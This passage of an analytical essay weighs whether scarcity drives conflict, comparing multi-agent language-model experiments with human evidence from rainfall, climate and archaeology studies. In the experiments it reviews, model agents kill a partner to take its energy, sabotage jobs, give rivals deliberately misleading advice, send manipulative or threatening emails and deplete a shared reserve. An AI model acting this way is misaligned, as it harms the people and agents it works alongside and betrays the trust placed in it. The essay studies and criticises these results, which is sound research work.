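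A proper repeat of the 2017 sweep would take relatively little compute. Training 20 pairs of agents at each of six levels of abundance would require 120 runs of 40 million steps, or 4.8 billion steps in all. By comparison, Agapiou and colleagues trained every agent for a billion steps, in dozens of games.

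## Testing language-model agents

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent already has behavioral tendencies when the game begins. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of human writing, including famine memoirs, lifeboat dilemmas, war stories and plenty of moral advice. They then train most current models further to be helpful and avoid harm. None of the studies below retrains the model during the game, so an agent that attacks on its first turn can't have learned to do so from the game's rewards. Earlier training may also keep an agent from ever attacking, whatever the payoffs.

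Scarcity also affects the two kinds of agent differently. For a reinforcement learner, scarce apples change the reward for each action over millions of steps. For a language-model agent, scarcity changes the text it reads, such as a low number beside the word "energy" or an empty list of nearby food. The wording can alter what the agent does even when the payoffs stay the same. A tester who writes "you will die" only in the scarce version has changed both the wording and the supply of resources.

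Earlier training could make language-model agents more or less prone to conflict. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world whose agents have varied personality traits, partly to counter the cooperative habits that safety training tends to leave. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) suggest an opposite influence in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, arguing that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it.

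Unlike the apple gatherers, language-model agents can remember an attack, write to a rival, offer a deal or lie. The effects of a shortage might therefore appear first in their messages, and a test that counted only killings would miss them.

### Two agents and nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other on a grid with no food. Each started with 20 units of energy, lost one per step if it stood still or two if it moved, and died when it ran out. Either could give energy to the other, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules and set no goal. They tested eight models with this prompt and with a version that added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

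| Model | Attacks, ordinary prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Gifts, ordinary prompt | Gifts, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |

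Five of the eight models never attacked, although the rules made attacking about as attractive as possible. Attacking used no energy, the attacker got everything the victim had, and no third agent could share the gain or intervene. An agent that stood still could last 20 steps on its own energy, and killing its partner at the start would roughly double that. No food would ever appear, so killing the partner could only postpone death, but the agents saw only their immediate surroundings and could not know this. Many pairs searched for food together until both died.

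The percentages rest on very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spreads they report for the number of gifts also fit six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary prompt and in one of six under the "game" prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. A model with no attacks in six trials could still have a true attack rate as high as 46%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Pooling the two Claude models and both prompts gives 24 trials without an attack, which lowers that limit to about 14%.

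A bigger problem for testing the claim about scarcity is the lack of a matching condition with plenty of food. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a larger simulation with food, with up to 60 agents over 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared a lot there and occasionally attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked. So some of the models that killed when starving also attacked when there was food to gather. Hunger may well have made them attack more often, but we can't tell from these two experiments because they also differ in group size, length and whether agents could reproduce.

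The percentages also don't separate first strikes from retaliation. In one case the researchers quote, the attacker mentions in its reasoning that its partner had already attacked it. Two agents that fear each other could produce a high attack rate even if neither would have killed for the energy alone.

### One extra sentence

If GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% is real, a sentence that changed no payoff had about as large an effect as scarcity could have. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the model's aggression reflects genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. A more modest explanation is that a prompt about dying of hunger beside a stranger resembles the opening of a survival story, and a model trained on such stories may continue it in the usual way. Calling the situation a game makes the prompt resemble a different kind of text.

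Results from the other models are inconclusive. The extra sentence made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the attack rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50% to zero. The paper's discussion reverses the Flash result, describing the model as peaceful under the ordinary prompt, which contradicts the paper's table. The word used for the attack seems to have mattered less than the framing, since "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack" gave results similar to "attack and kill" in preliminary runs.

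A second experiment makes it harder to attribute the attacks to a general survival instinct. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half its trials, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked and usually gave its energy away, obeyed in only a third of trials. If a single drive for self-preservation caused both behaviours, the models that killed to stay alive should have been the ones to avoid the poison. GPT-4o fits that pattern, since it also obeyed in only a third of trials, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly the opposite.

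The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4o was more aggressive than GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers also count among the larger models, never attacked. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. Since models from the same period differed this widely, there is little reason to expect the percentages to hold for newer ones.

### More aggression where food was plentiful

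*TerraLingua* includes an abundant condition, and the result there goes against the simple claim that scarcity makes agents more prone to conflict. Twenty agents begin on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each and live for at most 100 steps. They lose one unit per step, eat any food they walk onto, and can have offspring. They can also give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, or leave written notes for others to read. All agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each condition has five runs.

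A second language model read each agent's log and attached tags such as "aggression", meaning sustained hostility towards others. (It could err more under some conditions than others, as any automatic judge could.) Four of the eight conditions matter most here:

| Condition | Food | Steps of history each agent sees | Can agents read each other's notes? | Aggression tags per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
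| Core | Scarce, in clusters | 1 | Yes | Below 0.093 |
| Long memory | Scarce, in clusters | 20 | Yes | Below 0.093 |
| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread | 20 | Yes | 0.093 |
| Inert notes | Scarce, in clusters | 1 | No | 0.12 |

The abundant world had about one aggression tag for every 11 agents. It differs from the core condition in three ways, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of food. The long-memory condition is a fairer comparison because its agents had memories as long as those in the abundant world. Aggression was lower in that condition than under abundance, though the main text does not give the number. Longer memory alone therefore does not explain the extra aggression in the abundant world.

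The layout of the food might still explain the higher count of aggression tags under abundance. When food is everywhere, an agent can settle almost anywhere and have something to guard, and the labelling model recorded repeated attacks on agents that entered defended ground. Agents in the abundant world also interacted with more of the other agents, which gave them more chances to clash. The count of tags per agent does not adjust for this, so aggression per encounter may have been no higher than under scarcity.

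The prize effect is another possible explanation. These agents steal stored energy directly from each other, and a neighbour probably carries more of it where food is plentiful, so abundance would make each rival a richer target. In Gathering, by contrast, agents had nothing to gain from removing a rival when food was abundant. *TerraLingua* attributes the aggression to weaker survival pressure, which left agents free to defend territory instead of cooperating. Checking whether thieves chose the neighbours with the most energy could distinguish these explanations.

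The highest figure, 0.12, comes from a world where food was scarce and agents could write notes but not read them. Agents there also took energy from each other far more often than in any other condition. Food was equally scarce in the core condition and only the notes differed, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with abundance. The change in aggression came from whether agents could read each other's notes, which held food locations, plans for sharing and sometimes rules of conduct.

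The ranking depends partly on what the researchers counted. When the model labelled the combined logs of whole communities instead of those of single agents, aggression was most common under abundance, not in the world of unreadable notes. Each figure is an average over five runs, and survival time varied a good deal between runs. Populations with abundant food survived about 419 steps on average, compared with 755 for those with long memory and scarce food.

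Some of the hostility had nothing to do with hunger. In one core run, an agent took five units from a neighbour at step 3 and said it was observing the results. Both had started with 50 units and were far from starving. The neighbour took energy back in what it called self-defence, and the first agent soon left to avoid more trouble. Some thefts may be experiments encouraged by the prompt, which told agents that the world's deeper rules were waiting to be discovered and listed fighting among the things they might do.

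### Sabotage that pays nobody

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made work scarce instead of food. Five agents, each running on a different small model, earn energy by answering exam questions and use some whenever they generate text. An agent that runs out stops until another agent donates energy to it. The researchers offered 12 questions per day in the standard version and six in the scarce one. They ran each version ten times for 30 days, instructing the agents to maximise their own energy in five runs and the group's in the other five.

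Halving the number of jobs from 12 to six had no consistent effect. Under the selfish instruction, the three smallest models survived all 30 days in both cases. For the two larger models, the average time they stayed active fell from 14.0 days to 9.2 for one and rose from 5.2 to 7.2 for the other.

Six jobs for five agents is a mild shortage. Each agent could still have its own job, although only two of the six paid the top rate. Agents also used less energy deciding what to do, by about eight units a day under the selfish instruction and 14 under the group one. This seems to be because a shorter list took less text to think about. The shortage therefore made income harder to find but also reduced the energy agents needed to keep running.

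The instruction had a much clearer effect than the number of jobs. In the standard version, selfish agents never donated energy. Under the group instruction, one model donated in 29% of its actions, mostly to revive the larger models, and sometimes ran out of energy itself.

In a separate experiment, Hansen and colleagues let agents spend ten units of energy to sabotage a job so that no one could earn anything from it. Agents did this four times across all runs, and all four cases involved the model Qwen3-8B under the selfish instruction.

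These agents had no reason to sabotage anything. The saboteur spent energy, gave up its chance to work that day, and received nothing in return. It had been told to maximise its own energy, not to finish ahead of the others. Even a ruthless agent would have avoided sabotage under these rules, so the rarity of sabotage is not evidence of restraint. The researchers also offered sabotage only with the full 12 jobs. A better test would offer fewer jobs than there are agents and let an agent lock a rival out of a job that both want.

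Agents did work against each other indirectly, through the actions they recommended to one another each morning. Agents instructed to be selfish more often recommended the same job to several rivals while planning to do something else. Agents that complete the same job split its reward, so this advice was usually bad for those who followed it. Hansen and colleagues link the behaviour to the selfish instruction, not to a shortage of jobs.

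### Low stock and hard bargaining

The trading agents in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* run rival vending-machine businesses and email each other. They cannot attack, but they can threaten, and low stock went with 1.58 times the odds of a misaligned email. An exploratory breakdown shows which kinds of email were behind that figure:

| Kind of email | Odds when stock was low, relative to other times | 95% interval |
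|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1.07 | 0.70 to 1.63 |
| Manipulation | 8.61 | 2.60 to 39.15 |
| Price-fixing and threats | 0.86 | 0.31 to 2.35 |

Of these, threats are the closest to an attack, and there is no sign that they became more common, although the breakdown counts them together with price-fixing. The increase was in manipulation, such as false urgency or unfair terms presented as generous. The interval is very wide, and manipulation is also the category most open to interpretation, so the AI judges had the most room to disagree about it. Even so, the breakdown makes it less likely that agents short of stock were innocently checking their facts less carefully. That should have led to more false claims, which barely increased.

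The result also depends on the period. In the first half of the simulated year, the odds were 1.69 times as high when stock was low. In emails sent before any agent had dropped out of the run, they were 1.17 times as high, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.37. That second group has only 371 emails, too few to show that the link disappears.

The emails an agent had recently received predicted its conduct more reliably than its stock did. If one of the last five emails from a trading partner was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. When the researchers compared each agent with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times as high. A shortage that made one agent manipulative could therefore affect others that were well supplied. The odds of a misaligned email nevertheless fell by about a tenth for every 30 days of simulated time, which would leave them at roughly a quarter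 of their starting level after a year.

The label "misaligned" also covers agents that otherwise dealt in good faith. Senders kept 56.9% of the promises of money or goods they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% in neutral ones.

Differences between models were much larger than the difference associated with low stock. Across 13 models, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. The highest odds were about 17 times the lowest, although some models sent only a few dozen emails. A model's rank when running a vending business alone was unrelated to how often it sent misaligned emails.

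### Taking too much without attacking anyone

The cleanest comparison between scarcity and plenty comes from an experiment in which agents had no way to attack. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model act as households that produced electricity by day and fell 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each night, or 11 kWh across the group. Each household could request electricity from a shared reserve to cover its shortfall. The reserve renewed fastest when it was half full.

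In the main comparison, the researchers changed only the renewal rate. The reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round, depending on the condition. They kept the prompt, the opening reserve and the households' needs the same, a control that the survival studies lack. They ran three models, ten times at each rate.

When renewal could exceed demand, no model drew the reserve below half full, the level at which it renews fastest. When demand exceeded the maximum renewal rate by 10%, the reserve averaged 13% to 36% below that level, depending on the model. When demand exceeded it by 20%, the reserve averaged 39% to 58% below. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, and the agents could have avoided the damage by switching off some of their own demand.

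To see what outcomes were possible, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed how purely selfish households would behave with different discount factors. Households with a discount factor of 0.95 preserved the reserve at all four renewal rates, while those with 0.90 ran it down about as far as the language models did. The language models therefore acted like impatient households, although the calculation does not show that they weigh the future this way internally.

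In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future reward shot more, because a shot brought reward only later. An impatient agent may therefore drain a reserve quickly but be less likely to attack a rival, so evidence that scarcity leads to overuse does not show that it leads to attacks. This experiment could test that directly if agents had one more action, such as disconnecting a neighbour from the reserve for a few rounds.

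Johnson's study of overload has the same limit. In the more elaborate versions, each of the seven agents runs on a small, old language model, which reads recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and assigns probabilities to the next one. A program adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that the resource could serve. The sum, *p*<sub>LLM</sub>, is the model's implied chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and it makes a request with probability:

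$$p_{\text{eff}} = p\,p_{\text{LLM}} + (1-p)(1-p_{\text{LLM}})$$

An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. In some versions, *p* changes with experience. In the most elaborate version, agents with similar dispositions also form groups.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents at once, populations with different models and learning overloaded it more than the simplest population did, but they overloaded it less when it could serve more agents. This is largely because agents with similar dispositions tend to make requests at the same time. When groups can form, the seven agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one agent that joins neither. A bloc of three is too many for a resource with two places but not for one with four.

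The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated agents. In the simplest population, each agent flips a coin whose bias Johnson sets to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The other agents never learn either number. With one place and seven agents, the coin-flipping agents overload the resource about 26% of the time, against 91.5% for the agents that form groups. Some of that gap may come from the missing information rather than sophistication.

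Overload is not an attack because no agent can aim it at another. A request doesn't remove a rival or take anything from a particular agent, and the language models read only how many agents made requests, not which ones.

Collisions in Hansen and colleagues' simulation, which occur when several agents pick the same job, are also a poor measure of hostility. Under the selfish instruction, collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run when the researchers halved the number of jobs. They rose from 12.8 to 19.2 when the researchers instead removed the extra energy drain on larger models, so that no agent ran out of energy. More agents kept working, so more of them picked the same jobs.

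### What a fair test would take

The two-agent survival experiment could test the claim with a few changes. The tester would vary the food supply in several steps, from none to more than both agents could eat, while keeping the agents, their positions and the wording of the rules fixed. The tester would then repeat the series under several wordings, including one with the "game" sentence and one that doesn't mention death. If scarcity has an effect under one wording but not the others, the effect depends on the prompt as well as the shortage.

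In a further version, killing should bring the attacker no benefit. The victim's energy should be destroyed instead of transferred, and food should be plentiful enough that having one less competitor doesn't help. This control serves the same purpose as the harmless beam for reinforcement learners. If agents still attack at the same rate, they can't be attacking to get food.

Six trials per condition are far too few. A tester needs about 90 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack rate from 30% to 50%. In the condition without food, two agents that stand still last 20 steps, so 90 trials take about 3,600 calls to the model. That is few enough to repeat the test for every wording and each new model.

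### The results side by side

| Study | What was scarce | What the researchers measured | Result under scarcity | Could agents attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Food and energy | Trials with an attack | 0% to 83.3%, depending on the model; no matching test with plenty | Yes |
| *TerraLingua* | Food | Aggression tags per agent | Lower than with plenty, except where agents could not read each other's notes | Yes, by taking energy |
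| *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* | An agent's own stock | Misaligned emails | Higher, mainly through manipulation; less certain with other judges | No, but they could threaten |
| Hansen and colleagues | Jobs | Survival and collisions | Survival mixed, collisions higher | Sabotage only with all 12 jobs |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Renewal of a shared reserve | Depletion of the reserve | Higher | No |
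| Johnson | Places per agent | Overload | Sophisticated populations did worse than simple ones; with plenty they did better | No |

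## Comparing with people: what shortages have done

Evidence on what shortages do to people comes from case histories, chance changes in the weather and comparisons between communities. Much of the modern argument starts from the case histories Homer-Dixon published in 1994.

### Wars between states, clashes over migrants, and insurgency

Homer-Dixon led a team of thirty that tested three hypotheses about how scarcity of land, water, forests and fish might lead to violence. The team found little support for the first, that states go to war over these resources. He cites a list of twelve twentieth-century conflicts over resources, ten of which involved oil or minerals. Of the other two, the "Cod War" between Britain and Iceland involved very little violence, and the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras grew out of the migration of landless peasants. He suggests that states can turn oil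 and metal into military power faster than they can cropland. The countries that depend most on cropland also tend to be too poor to attack their neighbours.

River water came closest to an exception. In 1986 South Africa backed a successful coup in Lesotho, after thirty years of failed negotiations for water from Lesotho's mountains. Within months the two governments agreed on a huge water project. South Africa said it had acted because Lesotho sheltered guerrillas, which was surely a large part of the reason. Water was at most a second motive, which Homer-Dixon inferred from the timing.

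His second hypothesis, that scarcity drives people to migrate and that migration leads to ethnic violence, had substantial support. Bangladesh had about 0.08 hectares of cropland per person, and the team estimated that migrants from there had added 12 to 17 million people to neighbouring parts of India. In the Indian state of Assam, members of the Lalung tribe accused Bengali migrants of taking the best farmland. During a bitterly contested election in 1983, Lalung villagers killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in five hours. Homer-Dixon points out that migration alone doesn't explain such violence, since Canada, Thailand and Malawi all absorbed many migrants without conflict.

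Homer-Dixon's third hypothesis was that scarcity leads to insurgency by making people poorer and weakening the state. He found partial support for it, with better evidence on poverty than on the state. In the Philippines, population growth and unequal ownership of the fertile lowlands pushed millions of people onto steep hillsides. The hillsides eroded after the settlers cleared them, and communist rebels recruited there. Yet the rebellion waned after President Marcos fell, although economic conditions in the countryside had hardly improved. Homer-Dixon attributes the decline to a more legitimate government and the rebels' rigidity. If scarcity stayed about the same while the violence fell, it can explain only part of the violence.

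### What the case histories left out

A main criticism of the team was that it chose cases that seemed to show a link. In *Armed Conflict and the Environment*, Gleditsch (1998) reviewed the research and found little that was systematic. According to a summary published by the Wilson Center, he objected that researchers selected cases by their outcome, neglected political and economic causes, sometimes reversed cause and effect, and cited predicted wars as evidence. Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon replied that he called the concept of environmental scarcity muddy without explaining why.

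Gleditsch is right that violent cases alone cannot show how often scarcity leads to violence, but they can show how a shortage might lead to a killing if the history of each case is reliable.

Researchers can disagree about whether a shortage came just before a war. IGC's *Can climate change-induced resource scarcity increase the likelihood of conflict?*, a post from an economic research centre, presents Darfur as one of the clearest examples of drought leading to war. But Mildner and colleagues describe a 2010 study that used an index of vegetation for 1981 to 2006 and found no worsening just before the fighting. In Western Darfur the vegetation had improved. These findings don't fit a simple account of a new shortage followed by war, though earlier droughts may still have mattered, since people can lose their land long before they fight over it.

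Hauge and Ellingsen (1998), in *Beyond Environmental Scarcity*, tried to correct the selection problem by comparing countries with and without conflict. They linked environmental degradation to conflict, but found that economic development and type of government predicted conflict better, and that military spending best accounted for its severity. Mildner and colleagues report that a 2008 study also found economic factors more important than land degradation.

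These comparisons may slightly understate the effect of scarcity. If poor soil makes a country poor and poverty leads to rebellion, holding income constant removes that effect of the soil from the estimate. Leaving income out can also mislead, because poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways.

### Letting the rain decide

Another approach is to find something that affects people's income but that neither they nor their government can influence. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall. Simply comparing economic growth with civil war would be misleading, because war damages economies and businesses may stop investing when they expect one. War doesn't change rainfall, and the harvest depends on rain in most of sub-Saharan Africa, where farmers in the median country irrigate only 1% of the cropland.

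The method has two steps. The researchers first estimated how much economic growth moved with the rain, then asked whether that part of growth, and no other part, went with conflict. Leaving out some details, the two equations are:

$$\text{growth}_{t} = a + c_0\,\Delta R_{t} + c_1\,\Delta R_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

$$\text{conflict}_{t} = b + g_0\,\widehat{\text{growth}}_{t} + g_1\,\widehat{\text{growth}}_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

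Here Δ*R* is the proportional change in rainfall from the year before, and the hat marks growth predicted from rainfall alone. Each country has its own constants (*a* and *b*) and its own trend over time, so the comparison is between wetter and drier years in the same country.

The data covered 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, and 27% of the country-years had a civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths. A 20% fall in rain cut growth by about one percentage point in the same year and raised the risk of conflict in the next year by about 2.4 points. Each percentage point of lost growth raised the risk by an estimated 2.55 points, so a five-point drop in growth would raise it by more than 12 points, or nearly half of its average level.

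Miguel and colleagues offer two explanations but could not distinguish between them. When farming fails, young men may have less to lose by joining a militia (the opportunity cost in the harvester model), or a poorer state may be less able to suppress rebels. The effect was no smaller in richer or more democratic countries, but African countries in this period may have been too similar for a difference to show.

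### Where the rainfall method can break

The method assumes that rain affects conflict only through the economy. If a dry year also keeps roads passable, armies can reach each other more easily, and the extra battles will be wrongly attributed to lost income. Miguel and colleagues found no significant effect of rain on the length of usable roads, but the margin of error was several times the size of the estimate, so this check rules out very little. A more reassuring check found that next year's rain, which cannot affect this year's economy or wars, predicted neither.

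A weak link between rain and growth can also distort the estimate. The method in effect divides rain's effect on conflict by its effect on growth, so a small error in a small divisor becomes a large error in the answer. If a 20% fall in rain really cut growth by two points instead of one, each lost point would account for only about 1.2 points of risk. Statisticians measure the strength of the link with a figure called *F*, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least ten. Here it was 4.5, and the researchers themselves call the link somewhat weak.

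Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment that borrows the original's title, had already made the objection found in his 2013 paper, that a fall in rain may just follow a wet year. This can even reverse the sign of a result. Suppose that the risk of conflict depends on the amount of rain this year, last year and the year before, with weights α<sub>0</sub>, α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub>. If rainfall in one year is unrelated to rainfall in the next, a study that uses only changes will report this coefficient for last year's change:

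$$b=\frac{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-2\alpha_2}{3}$$

With weights of 1, 1 and 2, more rain means more conflict at every delay, yet *b* is about −0.67, so falling rain appears to cause conflict. Ciccone traced the original finding to a similar pattern, in which plentiful rain was linked to conflict two years later. In newer data running to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

*Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, a 2010 rebuttal of an earlier version of his comment, accused him of using faulty code and outdated data. In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath (2011) reran the original analysis with amounts of rain instead of changes in rainfall, as he had wanted. Each percentage point of lost growth was now associated with 1.9 percentage points of extra conflict risk, and the main test just missed the usual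 5% significance threshold, at 5.3%. They also defended using changes, arguing that people react strongly to having less than they are used to.

If changes in rainfall are what count, last year's rain and the previous year's should have equal and opposite effects. The estimates were close to that, at −0.115 and +0.110, but each had a standard error of nearly 0.08, so neither was clearly different from zero. The result fits the theory that changes count, but it does little to rule out Ciccone's reading.

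Miguel and Satyanath concede that rain no longer predicted African growth after 1999, perhaps because other parts of the economy had grown. Their method works only if rain affects income, so the later data can't show whether lost income causes war. They also report that new releases of the conflict and rainfall databases agreed only moderately with the old ones (correlations of 0.85 and 0.89), which could change results even for the same years. The finding is too sensitive to data revisions to support a precise estimate, but it is still fair evidence that losing farm income made war more likely in Africa in the 1980s and 1990s.

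People sometimes responded to drought by leaving, and fighting came only later. Miguel and colleagues write that droughts in the 1970s and 1980s killed many of the cattle of Niger's Tuareg herders, and that mass emigration to Algeria and Libya greatly reduced the danger of war. Fighting broke out after thousands had returned, when the rains failed again in 1989 and 1990 and the returnees were dissatisfied with a government compensation scheme.

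### Heat, rain and an average over 60 studies

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, pooled 60 studies. They included only studies that compared a place with itself at different times, or that they could reanalyse that way, which ruled out comparing, say, Norway with Nigeria. To put the results on one scale, they measured the effect on conflict of a one-standard-deviation shift (a typical departure from a place's own average) towards heat or towards too little or too much rain. Hsiang and Burke (2013), in *Climate, conflict, and social stability*, reviewed 50 studies and likewise found consistent support for a causal link between climate and conflict.

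The critics, including Ciccone and Gleditsch, responded with a commentary by 26 researchers. *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014) recalculated the average with different choices. The main estimates are percentage increases in the existing amount of conflict, so an 11.1% rise would take a region from 100 violent events a year to about 111.

| Who estimated it | Kind of conflict | Typical increase per standard deviation |
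|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues | Between individuals, such as assault | 2.3% (weighted average), 3.9% (median) |
| Hsiang and colleagues | Between groups, from riots to civil war | 11.1% (weighted average), 13.6% (median) |
| Hsiang and colleagues, temperature only | Between groups | 13.2% (weighted average) |
| Buhaug and colleagues | Civil conflict involving a state | 3.5% (median) |

One of the critics' complaints was that the studies overlapped. Of the 22 on modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, often in the same years. Treating overlapping studies as independent makes their average look more certain than it is. If ten independent studies each have a standard error of ten points, their average has a standard error of about three points. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, as Buhaug and colleagues estimated for one case of overlap, the standard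 error of the average is eight points.

They also objected to the choice of results. The only peer-reviewed source for the link between national rainfall and civil war was Miguel and colleagues' paper, which Ciccone and others had since disputed. The average took one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect. Their own version of the average kept all the main measures, looked only at civil conflict and used the previous period's weather throughout. The range around its 3.5% estimate included large effects in both directions.

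With a range that wide, the studies, treated this way, are consistent with both an effect of 11% and no effect. The restriction to civil conflict also leaves out fights between herders or villages. On the other hand, averaging land invasions, riots and wars is hard to defend if they have different causes, and Buhaug and colleagues say that their own average isn't the true one either.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014) that the critics had misclassified studies and made coding and statistical errors. They also said the original results held even under the critics' own rules for choosing studies. Buhaug and Nordkvelle, in *Climate and conflict* (2014), admitted a minor coding error and some unclear explanations but stood by their main concerns.

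The temperature results have a more basic weakness as evidence about scarcity, whichever side's average is used: heat may increase conflict without causing shortages. In all 27 modern estimates that Hsiang and colleagues collected, warmer conditions were associated with more conflict, which is very unlikely to be chance. But heat also makes drivers honk more and makes police officers readier to use force in training exercises, and no one in those studies was short of food. Some of the effect of a hot year on war could likewise come from heat itself. Hsiang and colleagues themselves call the route through lost income speculative. Very heavy rain is also associated with violence, and although floods can ruin harvests as droughts do, they can have many other effects.

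### What the experts agreed on

Five years later, people from both camps, including Buhaug and Burke, took part in a joint assessment. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed eleven experts on climate and conflict and had them estimate and rank causes of armed conflict within countries. All agreed that climate had had some effect. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%.

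The experts ranked low economic development, a weak state, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most influential causes of conflict. They ranked climate low and were least sure of its influence. Their judgements add no new data, since they had all read the same disputed studies. Their agreement is still informative, because researchers who had argued in print over the average effect broadly agreed that climate is a real but minor cause.

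According to IGC, a similar view, that climate is a "threat multiplier" that worsens existing tensions, has the most support among researchers and policymakers. On balance, the evidence favours a modest version of it. A sudden loss of income probably raises the risk of violence among people who live off the land under a weak government, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and most shortages do not end in war. Mildner and colleagues cite one comparison of countries in which greater demand on natural resources might even predict peace, because it goes with economic development.

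### Herders, skeletons and the fear of disaster

Civil wars involve governments, armies and recruiters, none of which exist in Gathering. Some smaller studies come closer to two agents in a field.

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, had herders from two areas of southern Namibia play a game. The herders shared a cultural background, but one area's pasture was much less productive. Each player could pay a little to destroy part of an anonymous partner's money, for no financial gain. Herders from the poorer pasture did this about twice as often. The researchers attribute the difference to long experience of competing for scarce grazing.

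Everyone played for the same amounts of money, so the herders were not responding to a shortage within the game. They seem to have brought a habit with them. A similar test for learned agents would move them from scarce fields to plentiful ones and count their shots, but Leibo and colleagues did not report one. The comparison between herders and others covers only two areas, so any other lasting difference between those areas could also explain the result.

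*Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (Allen, Bettinger and colleagues, 2016) reports on injuries in thousands of skeletons buried roughly 1,500 to 230 years ago. Wounds from sharp weapons were more common where the land produced less plant growth, and plant growth predicted these wounds better than how complex and hierarchical the local society was. Skull injuries from blows were related to neither. The study estimated plant growth from modern satellite data, so its ranking of places is reliable only if the areas that are more productive today were also more productive then. The wounds also don't show whether the victims died in fights over food.

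In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War*, Ember and Ember (1992) compared 186 mostly preindustrial societies. They found that chronic, expected food shortage was a poor predictor of how often a society went to war, and that a history of unpredictable disasters that destroyed food, such as droughts, floods and locusts, was a much better one. They suggest that people went to war partly to protect themselves against losses they feared but could not foresee, and that mistrust of other groups also contributed. Their evidence is correlational and relies on ethnographers' descriptions, so societies that were already warlike may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

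### How this compares with Gathering

Scarcity in Gathering lasted for the whole of an agent's training. The studies of Californian skeletons and Namibian herders also compare lasting conditions, and their results agree with Gathering's. Hsiang and colleagues excluded comparisons of this kind because communities in rich and poor places differ in more than their food. Leibo and colleagues, unlike archaeologists, could make two fields identical except for the supply of apples and how long a tagged agent was removed from play.

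The rainfall studies offer stronger evidence of a cause, but they examine years when a place gets less rain than usual, and the apple experiment never cut the supply of agents used to plenty. The closest match is the brief shortage in the harvester model, where agents temporarily lose less by fighting but can still win as much as before. The rainfall results therefore neither confirm the apple result nor count against it.

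Ember and Ember's finding fits Gathering worst. Apples in Gathering returned after a fixed number of steps, so the shortage was chronic and predictable, the kind that did not predict war among people. The agents had no memory of earlier shortages. They also could not store apples, so even an agent that expected a shortage could not have stocked up. An experimenter could test the effect of fear of disaster by giving agents memory and a way to store food, then comparing two fields with the same average supply, one steady and the other liable to fail without warning.

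Gathering's agents also could not leave the grid. The Tuareg herders could leave Niger, and millions of Bangladeshis moved to India, where violence broke out in some places and not in others. The two agents had to share the grid or fight over it, so the game could not show how often scarcity makes people leave instead.

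## Comparing with people: when plenty led to fighting

Malthus believed that hunger drove barbarian tribes from home and that the hope of plunder drew them towards richer regions. Since about 2000, many researchers have looked for that second motive in modern wars. In some of the places they studied, violence rose when a resource became more plentiful or more valuable, contrary to the simple claim that scarcity leads to more conflict than abundance does.

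### Does resource wealth feed civil war?

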